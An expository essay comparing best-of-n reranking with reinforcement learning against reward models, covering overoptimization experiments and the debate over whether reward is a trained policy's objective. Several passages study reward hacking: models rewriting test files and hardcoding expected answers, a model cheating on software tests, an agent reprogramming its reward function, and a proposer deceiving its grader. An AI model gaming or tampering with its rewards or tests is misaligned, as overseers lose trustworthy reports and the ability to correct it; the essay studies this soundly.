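Most experiments on overoptimization study either training or search, and they use different reward models, base policies and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues applied both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to the same base policy with the same reward models, and measured how the true reward changed as they optimized harder. Later comparisons mostly build on their design.

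### The founding experiment

The main base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned to imitate human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold reward model, which stood in for human judgement, came from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They fitted proxy reward models of various sizes to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

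They drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt for best-of-n sampling. For training, they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. They also shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the base policy averaged zero and the scores had a standard deviation of one.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, but the curves had different shapes. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves roughly like a distance. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

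best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β have separate values for each method and each proxy. A higher α makes the gold score rise faster, and a higher β makes it start falling sooner.

The gold score peaks where the derivative of R is zero. For best-of-n, this gives

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, it gives

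α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = βd

Suppose, using invented constants, that best-of-n has an α of 1 and a β of 0.2. Its gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 drafts. If reinforcement learning has an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, its gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, or 20 nats. Best-of-n loses its entire gain when d reaches twice its value at the peak, while reinforcement learning does so at 2.7 times.

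Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several forms on their data, not by deriving them from theory. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger because they chose it using results for up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats) before running the experiment with 60,000 drafts (about 10 nats), which it predicted well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the base policy, where its slope is infinite. They tried removing the infinite slope by replacing log d with log(1 + d), but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse.

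### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores with both methods. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size and only β fell as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly postponed the decline. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With the invented constants above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raise the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1.

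Gao and colleagues think that β mostly reflects outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length stops helping. They think ordinary noise in the scores only slows the rise.

The number of comparisons also mattered, but no clean formula emerged for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

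Policy size had surprisingly little effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, as expected given its better starting answers. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they doubted that either policy could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warn that the formulas may not hold for policies that can.

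The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 drafts was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 drafts, the best was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, it was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The gold reward model scored this answer above the sponge, the usual solution to the riddle, so it also makes errors, which the experiment treats as correct scores.

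The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what developers would gain by refitting the reward model during training. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with the same α and β. The total gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the peak for a single round, the gold score is βd, so k rounds covering the same total distance would multiply it by 1 + log k, or about 2.4 for four rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

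### Why KL divergence cannot rank the methods

Best-of-n looks far more efficient than reinforcement learning when compared by KL divergence from the initial policy, measured in nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence to raise the gold score, and also much more before the gold score fell.

Every draft in best-of-n comes from the base policy, so the divergence grows only with log n. In training, each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. If successive updates push in similar directions, the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. A run that reached 1 nat after 100 steps would then reach about 100 nats after 1,000. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this quadratic growth in their runs without a KL penalty.

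Some of this divergence may also be harmless drift in phrasing unrelated to the reward. A trained policy at 20 nats may therefore have exploited the reward model no more than best-of-n has at 6 nats.

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods more fairly by plotting the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods optimize. Plotted this way, the two curves looked much more alike. The trained policy had a lower gold score than best-of-n at low proxy scores, but it later reached a higher peak.

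The higher peak comes from one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, so it may not hold elsewhere. It is still evidence against the idea that training must do more damage because it moves the policy further. In these runs, an explicit KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping.

### What later replications support

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the experiment with open models from the Pythia family and found similar trends for both methods. But overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-n with the number of drafts the researchers could generate, so they added 25 percent noise to the labels to make it visible. With PPO, overoptimization grew with longer training. At the number of drafts most developers would use, best-of-n with a reasonable reward model may never reach the point where more drafts make the output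 worse.

Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version in 2026. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained the proxies on up to 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. They compared best-of-n with the tilted distribution, which ideal training with a KL penalty would reach. In both cases, the gain followed their square-root law, in which either the divergence or the number of comparisons limits the gain. This result agrees with the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves and adds the missing rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data.

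It is weaker evidence about real training. The tilted distribution diverges only in ways that raise the proxy score, while a trained network can also drift in other ways. Aouad and colleagues' formula also levels off where Gao and colleagues' formulas turn down, so it doesn't predict how much a developer would lose by optimizing too far.

### Rank and margin in a three-answer example

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the chatbot can give only three answers to the question about the wine stain. Answer A is useless, answer B works, and answer C recommends mixing cleaning products that together give off toxic gas. Two faulty reward models both rank C first, but by different margins.

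| Answer | Base probability | True value | Score, wide margin | Score, narrow margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | −5 | 3 | 1.1 |

Best-of-n returns A only if every draft is A, which has probability 0.70^n. It returns C if at least one draft is C, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n. In the remaining cases it returns B. The mean true value is therefore

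(0.99^n − 0.70^n) − 5(1 − 0.99^n) = 6 · 0.99^n − 0.70^n − 5

For training, take the tilted distribution, with τ as the weight of the KL penalty. These are the mean true values:

| Method | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy (n = 1) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Best-of-64 | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| Tilted, τ = 6 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Tilted, τ = 1 | −0.13 | 0.42 |
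| Tilted, τ = 0.25 | −4.94 | 0.68 |
| Tilted, τ = 0.05 | −5.00 | −0.22 |

Best-of-n gives the same results with both reward models because they rank the answers in the same order. Sampling a few drafts helps because B soon appears and is chosen over A, while C is still rare. With 64 drafts, there is a 47 percent chance that C appears at least once, and it is chosen whenever it appears.

The tilted policy does badly when the margin is wide. Even mild tilting raises the odds of C much faster than the odds of B, so its true value never exceeds the base policy's by more than 0.01. When the margin is narrow, the tilted policy beats best-of-n at every n. With τ at 0.25, it raises the probability of B from 29 to 91 percent, while C rises only from 1 to 5 percent. But lowering τ much further ruins the result, because even a lead of 0.1 eventually shifts most of the probability to C.

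Individual training updates also depend on the margin. Suppose a group of eight drafts contains five copies of A, two of B and one of C. With the wide margin, C's score exceeds the group's average by 6.3 times as much as B's does, so the update pushes 6.3 times as hard towards the copy of C as towards each copy of B. With the narrow margin, the ratio is only 1.2.

Which method fails first therefore depends on how highly the reward model scores exploits. Best-of-n with many drafts is more vulnerable to an exploit that narrowly outscores the best honest answer, while training is more vulnerable to one with a very high score, provided the policy produces it often enough for the updates to reinforce it.

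### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The same difference means a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be a poor choice for training. Razin and colleagues study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own outputs on one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled outputs, so it is low when the likely outputs all score about the same.

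They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. This holds regardless of the reward model's accuracy. For best-of-n, by contrast, they show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

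In the three-answer example, suppose a third reward model gives every answer its true value, and a fourth gives every answer one hundredth of that. Both rank the answers correctly, and best-of-16 reaches a mean true value of 0.996 with either. With τ at 1, the tilted policy reaches 0.53 with the third model but stays at 0.24 with the fourth.

If a reward model compresses every gap between scores by the same factor, a developer can lower τ to compensate. Gao and colleagues also expected that rescaling all the scores would make little difference to their PPO runs, because their optimizer, Adam, adjusts for the overall scale of the loss. But no single change of scale can correct a reward model that separates outputs widely on some prompts, or among outputs that the policy rarely gives, yet barely separates the likely outputs on the prompts that matter.

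Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own outputs. They also built a reward model that ranked outputs exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the policy with each of these reward models and with ArmoRM itself.

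The reward variance of the five proxies ranged from 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.26 for ArmoRM and 0.11 for the compressed copy. The proxies correctly ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own outputs. But training with the compressed copy raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with a proxy could work better than training directly on the ground truth.

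After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. It correlated best, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy that measured accuracy on both the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. These correlations come from very few reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner, and some could reverse. Variance determined how quickly the policy changed, but accuracy still affected the final policy.

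A second set of experiments used four publicly available reward models and several policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest reward variance, produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was too inaccurate to produce a comparable gain in the ground-truth reward. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, because outputs that are likely under one policy may be rare under another.

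### Reward models that select well but train badly

Malik and colleagues tested whether accuracy on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts how useful a reward model is for each method. In the best-of-n experiment, the chatbot Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per question. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test score of the answers they picked.

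The training experiment used PPO to train the same chatbot with each of 17 reward models. The PPO scores are the chatbot's averages on nine tests at the best checkpoint. It had averaged 54.1 before this training. Each cell below gives the range within a group of reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward models | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
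|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with training prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three weak ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 drafts, but PPO with them improved the chatbot very little. One had the highest best-of-16 result in the table, 56.4, yet PPO with it raised the chatbot's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. PPO with a Tulu-based reward model raised the average to 60.2, although that reward model's best-of-16 result was only 48.0. Among the nine Tulu-based models in the first row, benchmark accuracy varied widely but had almost no effect on training.

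Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same family as the policy. The gap remained when they repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty. The reason for the gap is less clear. The same chatbot wrote the drafts for best-of-16 and served as the starting point for PPO, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently rank its ordinary answers well, at least on the test questions. They may have given those answers scores that were too close together, as in Razin and colleagues' theory, or their scores may have become unreliable once training changed the answers.

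Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, which suggests a third explanation. This bias has little effect when one chatbot writes all 16 drafts, but PPO can gradually move the chatbot towards the style that scores well. The result fits the distinction between rank and margin, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that margins caused the failure.

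A reward model's accuracy can help predict results from both methods when the comparisons suit the task. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of generally good answers that differ in whether they meet one particular user's needs. The best reward model chose correctly in at most 76 percent of cases. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on these pairs correlated better with results from both best-of-n and PPO than accuracy on earlier benchmarks did.

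### Evidence from mathematical reasoning

Mathematics allows a comparison without a gold reward model, because a program can check the final answer. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 public reward models on competition problems. Some were process reward models, which score each step, so they combined the step scores into one score per solution. They used each reward model for both best-of-64 and PPO, with two policies: a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in maths and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

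For each reward model, they also drew 1,024 solutions per problem and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the true reward and to the proxy score. If f is the fitted curve for the true reward and g the curve for the proxy, their measure of overoptimization is

γ = ∫ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫ f(d) dd

with d running from 0 to its value at 1,024 drafts, or about 5.9 nats. A γ of zero means that the proxy score rises exactly as the true reward does.

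Kim and colleagues measured γ using best-of-n alone, but it also predicted the PPO results, explaining more than 70 percent of the variation between reward models. On these problems, reward models that led best-of-n to choose bad answers were usually worse for training too. The three-answer example shows how the two methods can give different results, but real reward models may have many errors that harm both. The two policies predate chatbots that routinely write long chains of reasoning, so the result may not hold for those models.

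Measuring γ took more than 500,000 generated solutions per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needed fewer. Scores on a test that compared human-written correct solutions with incorrect ones from GPT-4, as the original RewardBench did for maths, explained at most 3 percent of the variation in γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written versions averaged 407, so a reward model could score well on this test by responding to length. Scores on a test that compared three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models explained 84 to 94 percent of the variation.

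The choice between the methods also depends on how many samples it would take to match the effect of training. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates this for a task in which models write programs that draw pictures. It compares the best score among N samples from an early checkpoint with the best among N from later checkpoints. The later checkpoints were better at every N tested, but their lead shrank as N grew. Extending the trend suggests that the early checkpoint would need between 1 million and 100 million samples to catch up. The paper cites earlier work on maths that put the crossover at 100 to 1,000 samples.

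The estimate for graphics extrapolates a straight line over several orders of magnitude, so the exact figures are doubtful. The contrast with maths is still plausible, because best-of-n can match training quickly if the base policy already gives the good answers once in a few hundred drafts. Both figures compare the highest score or success among many samples, so neither shows how well a system would do if it had to choose its answer with an imperfect reward model.

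## Which system has the reward model as its objective

Suppose developers discover after releasing a chatbot that the reward model overrates flattery, and they fit a better one. If they use the reward model to rerank drafts, they can swap in the new one and the chatbot's answers will immediately be less flattering. If they instead trained the chatbot against the old reward model, its answers won't change until they train it again with the new one.

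It is tempting to conclude that the reranked chatbot has the reward model as its objective and the trained one doesn't. That is roughly right, but people can mean different things by a system's objective, and a system can fit one meaning without fitting the others. Each meaning suggests a test:

- Behaviour test: the system acts as if it were maximizing the function.
- Consultation test: the system computes the function when it chooses, and its choice depends on the result.
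- Replacement test: when someone replaces the function, the system's choices change to suit the new one, without retraining.

The behaviour test is the easiest to run and the least informative. If a trained chatbot's answers lie on average at the 95th percentile of the base policy's drafts, their scores look much like those of best-of-19, and we can't tell from the outputs alone which system produced them. A system can also pass by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

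The consultation test requires looking inside the system. A system doesn't pass just by running the reward model, since a chatbot could record every draft's score and then return a draft at random.

The replacement test reveals that case as long as the new function ranks the available drafts differently from the old one. The clearest replacement is the old score with its sign reversed. The trained chatbot then answers as before, but best-of-16 returns the draft it would previously have ranked last, which is on average at about the 6th percentile of the old score instead of the 94th.

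### Habits in rats

Psychologists used a version of the replacement test on animals long before chatbots existed. In experiments that Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues published from the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then gave some of the rats the same food away from the lever and made them ill, so they came to dislike it. Back at the lever, which no longer delivered food, moderately trained rats that disliked the food pressed less than those that still liked it. Rats with much longer training kept pressing even though they had come to dislike the food.

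The lever gave no food during the test because otherwise the rats could have learned from each unpleasant mouthful to press less, which would amount to retraining. Dickinson called behaviour goal-directed if it changed at once, and a habit if it persisted.

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a computational account in which the brain has two controllers. One searches a tree of predicted outcomes, so a change in the value of food affects its choices immediately. The other stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards, and doesn't update it until the animal experiences new outcomes. In their account, the controller with the more certain estimates takes over, which would explain why long training turns an action into a habit.

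Millidge draws on the same literature to argue that people optimize in both ways. They respond almost entirely from learned habit when a task is familiar or they are multitasking, and they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gets the mouse to the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for stepping left. If the experimenters lower the chance that the cheese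 is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns of this, it should step left.

"Discovering Agents" uses a causal graph with one set of variables for what happens on a given occasion, such as a mouse's position, and another for the rules that determine what happens. The sign of an agent is that its decision rule changes when the other rules change. Replacing a reward model changes one of those other rules, the one that turns an answer into a score.

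A thermostat is not an agent under this definition. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat and its designers together do form an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent and the frozen policy generally isn't. The trained chatbot's result therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. If the training process is included, the system passes the replacement test, but only after another training run.

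*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues do not settle which variables count as rules. The same causal model can contain an agent if someone includes the rule variables and no agent if they leave them out. The paper also objects that the method assumes some variables represent utilities and is theoretical rather than practical. These objections matter less for the chatbots, because the reward model is a separate file that developers can replace, and it is the test's candidate objective from the start.

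The choice of what to vary still matters. If users stopped liking long answers, neither chatbot would adapt, because the reward model is frozen too. The reranked chatbot's answers would change if the reward model changed, but not if only users' preferences did.

### Results for each system

| System | Behaviour test | Consultation test | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained chatbot | Often passes on familiar prompts | Fails | Fails |
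| Reranked chatbot | Passes among its n drafts | Passes | Passes among its n drafts |
| Model that writes the drafts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Search with a learned value function | Passes when the values are accurate | Passes for complete responses | Passes in part |

The trained chatbot scores highly because of past updates. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) separates goals as target states from goals as success metrics. The reward model was the chatbot's success metric, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot acts to bring about a high score. Once training stops, the chatbot keeps acting, but feedback no longer changes it. People, by contrast, keep learning as they act. A chatbot that developers retrained every night would be closer to the human case, and a new reward model would gradually change its answers.

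Best-of-n passes all three tests only as a whole system. The model that writes the drafts has no access to the reward model and would write the same drafts if the reward model were replaced. This limits how much a replacement can achieve. If 90 percent of the base policy's drafts flatter the user, all 16 drafts will do so on about 19 percent of questions (0.9^16). On those questions, the chosen answer will flatter the user even if the new reward model always ranks flattery last.

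### Stale value functions

Tree search complicates the replacement test because it often uses a learned value function as well as the reward model. Developers fitted the value function to the old reward model's scores, and it stays the same when they replace the reward model.

Suppose the old reward model gave high scores to answers that recommended bleach for the wine stain, and the new one gives them low scores. The value function still assigns 1.8 to the opening "Bleach" and 1.2 to "Blot", but under the new reward model their completions would average 0.2 and 1.5. A beam search that keeps one opening will keep "Bleach", and will use the new reward model only to choose the best of several answers about bleach. Best-of-n with the new reward model would easily find an answer that begins with "Blot" if the base policy often starts that way.

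Monte Carlo tree search can recover from an old value function if it completes responses and scores them with the new reward model. Suppose it counts each opening's old value as one visit. After one completion of "Bleach" that scores 0.2, the average for "Bleach" falls from 1.8 to 1.0, below the value of "Blot". But a search that evaluates every new prefix with the old value function will keep adding the old preferences to its averages.

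The outdated value function takes less work to update than a trained policy. It is fit to completions by the base policy, which hasn't changed, so developers who saved the sampled responses can rescore them with the new reward model and refit the value function. If the value is an average reward and the new reward equals the old reward r plus a correction c, they only need to learn the average correction for each prefix. This shortcut fails for the exact values used to sample from the tilted distribution, because the average of exp((r + c)/τ) is not generally the old average multiplied by the average of exp(c/τ).

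A search avoids this problem if it completes every candidate before scoring it, or if the function that developers replace is the process reward model that scores each step. Millidge notes that successful planning systems such as AlphaGo nonetheless rely heavily on learned value functions, which make the search far more efficient. Much of that efficiency comes from storing conclusions that may no longer be correct once the objective changes.

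### Turner's argument about trained policies

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the best-known case against treating reward as a trained system's objective. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, such an agent would give up a pizza to get the reward that normally comes from eating it. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include PPO.

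Turner begins by explaining that reward in these algorithms determines the size and direction of an update to the network, as in the policy-gradient formula. He suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of "reward". Nobody disputes how the update is calculated, but one reader suggested that the rest of the disagreement was partly verbal, since training does look for a policy with high reward, whatever the resulting policy aims at. Turner answered that prominent researchers also make the stronger claim that the policy itself aims at reward. By his account, Yoshua Bengio told an alignment workshop that trained policies would by default maximize reward even outside the situations they had trained on.

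The next premise is that updates mostly build on the processing that already guides behaviour, and that this processing is about the task. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing images of trash and controlling its arm, so the updates strengthen its tendency to pick up trash when it sees some. Nothing has yet strengthened thoughts about the button. Turner compares expecting the robot to seek reward at first to expecting it to try to make a wall blue because it happens to work in a room with blue walls.

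This premise is weaker for a language model, because its pretraining text includes a great deal about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. Some of its first drafts may already contain reasoning about how to score well, and training will strengthen that reasoning if those drafts receive more reward. Turner said in the essay that he hadn't analysed pretrained models. He has since accepted that the argument from early training fails for them, though he still predicts that standard training won't by itself produce a reward optimizer.

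Turner then points out that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to the policy with the most reward require the agent to explore far more widely than any real agent does. If they applied to people, he says, everyone would eventually end up seeking out a rewarding enough drug, even one on the other side of the world. This part of the argument holds up well for chatbots, whose training runs sample only a small share of the answers they could give. But it shows only that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely.

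A more common argument is that training selects for policies that get high reward, so it should produce policies that have reward as their objective. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who care mainly about fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours a policy that seeks red objects just as much as one that seeks reward.

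But this equality holds only while reward and what accompanies it agree, and a reward model's errors make them differ. Two policies might differ on 5 percent of training prompts, where the reward model prefers a worse answer. If one policy gives the better answer and the other gives the preferred one, the second earns more reward, so training favours it. This doesn't prove that the second policy aims at the score, because a few separate habits, such as writing at length and praising the user, could produce the same answers. Turner concedes that when a system trains on many different tasks, thinking about reward can help on all of them, while a skill such as solving mazes helps on only one.

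His last premise is that a capable agent would protect the goals it already has. A robot that cares about tidy rooms would foresee that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button, so it wouldn't press it. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the agent must be able to predict how training will change it and must have acquired its other goals before it can press the button. The models in *Countdown-Code* didn't need such foresight to learn to rewrite their tests.

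Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, later clarified that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely. He gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on software tests. He still accepts that reward is not a policy's goal by definition. Turner regards cheating on tests as an unintended way of satisfying the task's specification, which a model can do without having reward as its goal.

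A model's behaviour in training can't show whether it seeks reward or tampers with tests out of habit, even when it carries cheating over to a new task, as in *Countdown-Code*. Researchers could learn more by truthfully telling such a model that a test it can't modify now determines the reward, then checking whether it stops tampering. Continued tampering would suggest a habit. A model that stopped might be seeking reward, but it might also just be following instructions.

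### Does the policy contain the reward model?

Another reply to Turner uses the implicit reward, which is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained and base policies give an answer. If training reaches its optimum, the implicit reward ranks answers as the reward model does. On this view, the trained chatbot does have the reward model as its objective, because it contains the reward model in another form.

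But the chatbot doesn't compute that log-ratio when it answers. Policies trained without any reward model also have an implicit reward, so having one doesn't show that a policy pursues it. If the developers replace the reward model, the log-ratio doesn't change. The implicit reward helps a policy pass the behaviour test, almost by construction, but doesn't change the other results.

If a developer used the log-ratio to rerank drafts, this implicit reward would be the objective of the resulting system, because the system would use it on every question and would behave differently if it were replaced. A trained policy could also represent its reward model internally and plan with it, but that claim would need evidence of internal planning, which the implicit reward doesn't provide.

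### Reward signals and utility functions

Turner accepts that reward is the target of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with unlimited computation to maximize its future reward. Millidge likewise says that reward is the target of direct optimizers. But a planner can use a reward function in two ways that lead to different behaviour. It can predict the rewards it will receive and maximize those, or it can predict outcomes and evaluate them with its current reward function.

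Daniel Dewey discussed the second approach in 2011, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, develop it as current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. If S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t are the reward function's parameters at that step, the two planners maximize the expected values of

reward signal: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

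current reward function: Σ R(S_t; Θ_now)

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose ten steps remain and the agent has two plans. It can keep one diamond in the goal area for all ten steps, or leave the area empty and reprogram the reward function to return 100 at every step. A planner that maximizes the reward signal compares 10 with 1,000 and reprograms the function, while a planner that scores both plans with its current reward function compares 10 with 0 and moves the diamond.

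*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this solution is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward function's parameters. A reranked chatbot meets that condition because it runs the reward model itself, scoring the text of each draft as it stands. A draft might lead users to click in ways that distort next month's reward model, but that effect doesn't raise the draft's score today.

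Using the current reward function removes the incentive to tamper with it but does not correct its errors. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering, or inappropriately influencing the reward process, from gaming a reward function that stays intact. The models in *Countdown-Code* did both. They tampered with the reward process by rewriting the test file, and they gamed unchanged tests by writing the expected answers into the code. They learned both behaviors by reinforcement, so a policy can tamper with its reward without having planned to.

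A long-term planner that evaluates futures with its current reward function could also have a reason to stop the developers from replacing that function, because futures with a replacement may score worse under the current one. Everitt and colleagues count preventing the replacement as a form of tampering. The reranked chatbot has no such reason, because it scores each draft without predicting what the developers will do.

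### Whether the score should be the objective

The main advantage of keeping the reward model as the objective is that developers can find and correct faults after deployment. They can use it to score any text, including text the chatbot has never written. Before loading a new reward model, they can rescore last week's drafts with it and read the cases where the top-scoring draft changes. With a trained policy, they would have to complete another training run to see the effect. But inspecting a reward model mostly means testing it, since nobody can read from billions of weights what it will score highly, and tests may miss a rare exploit.

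Turner separately argues against building systems whose main aim is a high evaluation. If one component proposes plans and another grades them, the grader will badly overrate some plans when the range is large enough. A proposer that aims only for a high grade has an incentive to find those plans, and it gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. One part of the system is then working to deceive another. Turner thinks this holds even for simple goals such as making diamonds, because the system seeks plans that the grader rates as making diamonds, whether or not they do.

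He illustrates this with two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike when young. As the second child comes to understand his mother better, he finds ways to raise her opinion of him without working, and he has no reason to avoid them. The first child can also make mistakes, but he isn't looking for ways to fool himself.

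Ordinary best-of-n is a mild case. The system as a whole selects for the score, but the model that writes the drafts doesn't search for ways to fool the reward model, and sixteen drafts are a tiny sample of the possible answers. Turner says that choosing the best of a few plans is not the pattern he objects to, and that the problem should be manageable when there are few possible actions. His argument applies more strongly to wide searches, which can build an exploit one step at a time.

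Critics reply that the alternative has the same problem. A trainer who tries to instil a love of diamonds may accidentally reward pictures of diamonds, and the resulting agent will then pursue pictures with all its ability, which for the trainer is as much an exploit as fooling a grader. Turner answers that values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, because the agent doesn't search for the inputs on which its own values fail, whereas one badly overrated plan can be enough to ruin a system that searches for high grades. The critics doubt that this answer is sufficient, since the outcome depends on how large the errors are in each case. They add that a grader only has to be good enough to withstand the particular system it grades, and that developers can keep improving it.

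The experiments with chatbots support part of each position. Accuracy fell when best-of-n sampling used a weak reward model to select from hundreds of drafts, as Turner's argument predicts. But training against a flawed reward also produced exploits. Removing the evaluator after training stops the search for new errors, but it doesn't correct what the policy already learned from a flawed score.

### Aiming at what the score measures

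A system that aims at quality would treat the reward model's score as evidence of it. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise. A familiar kind of draft scores 1.5, with a noise variance of 0.5, and a strange one scores 3, with a noise variance of 9. Given these scores, the expected true reward is 1.5/(1 + 0.5) = 1.0 for the familiar draft and 3/(1 + 9) = 0.3 for the strange one. The system would therefore return the familiar draft, whereas a system that aims at the score would return the strange one.

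Yu, Wu and Block's penalty for unfamiliar drafts moves best-of-n in this direction, but the difficulty remains because the system now maximizes a corrected score, and the estimate of unfamiliarity has its own errors. A large enough search will favour drafts that get too high a score from the reward model and too small a penalty.

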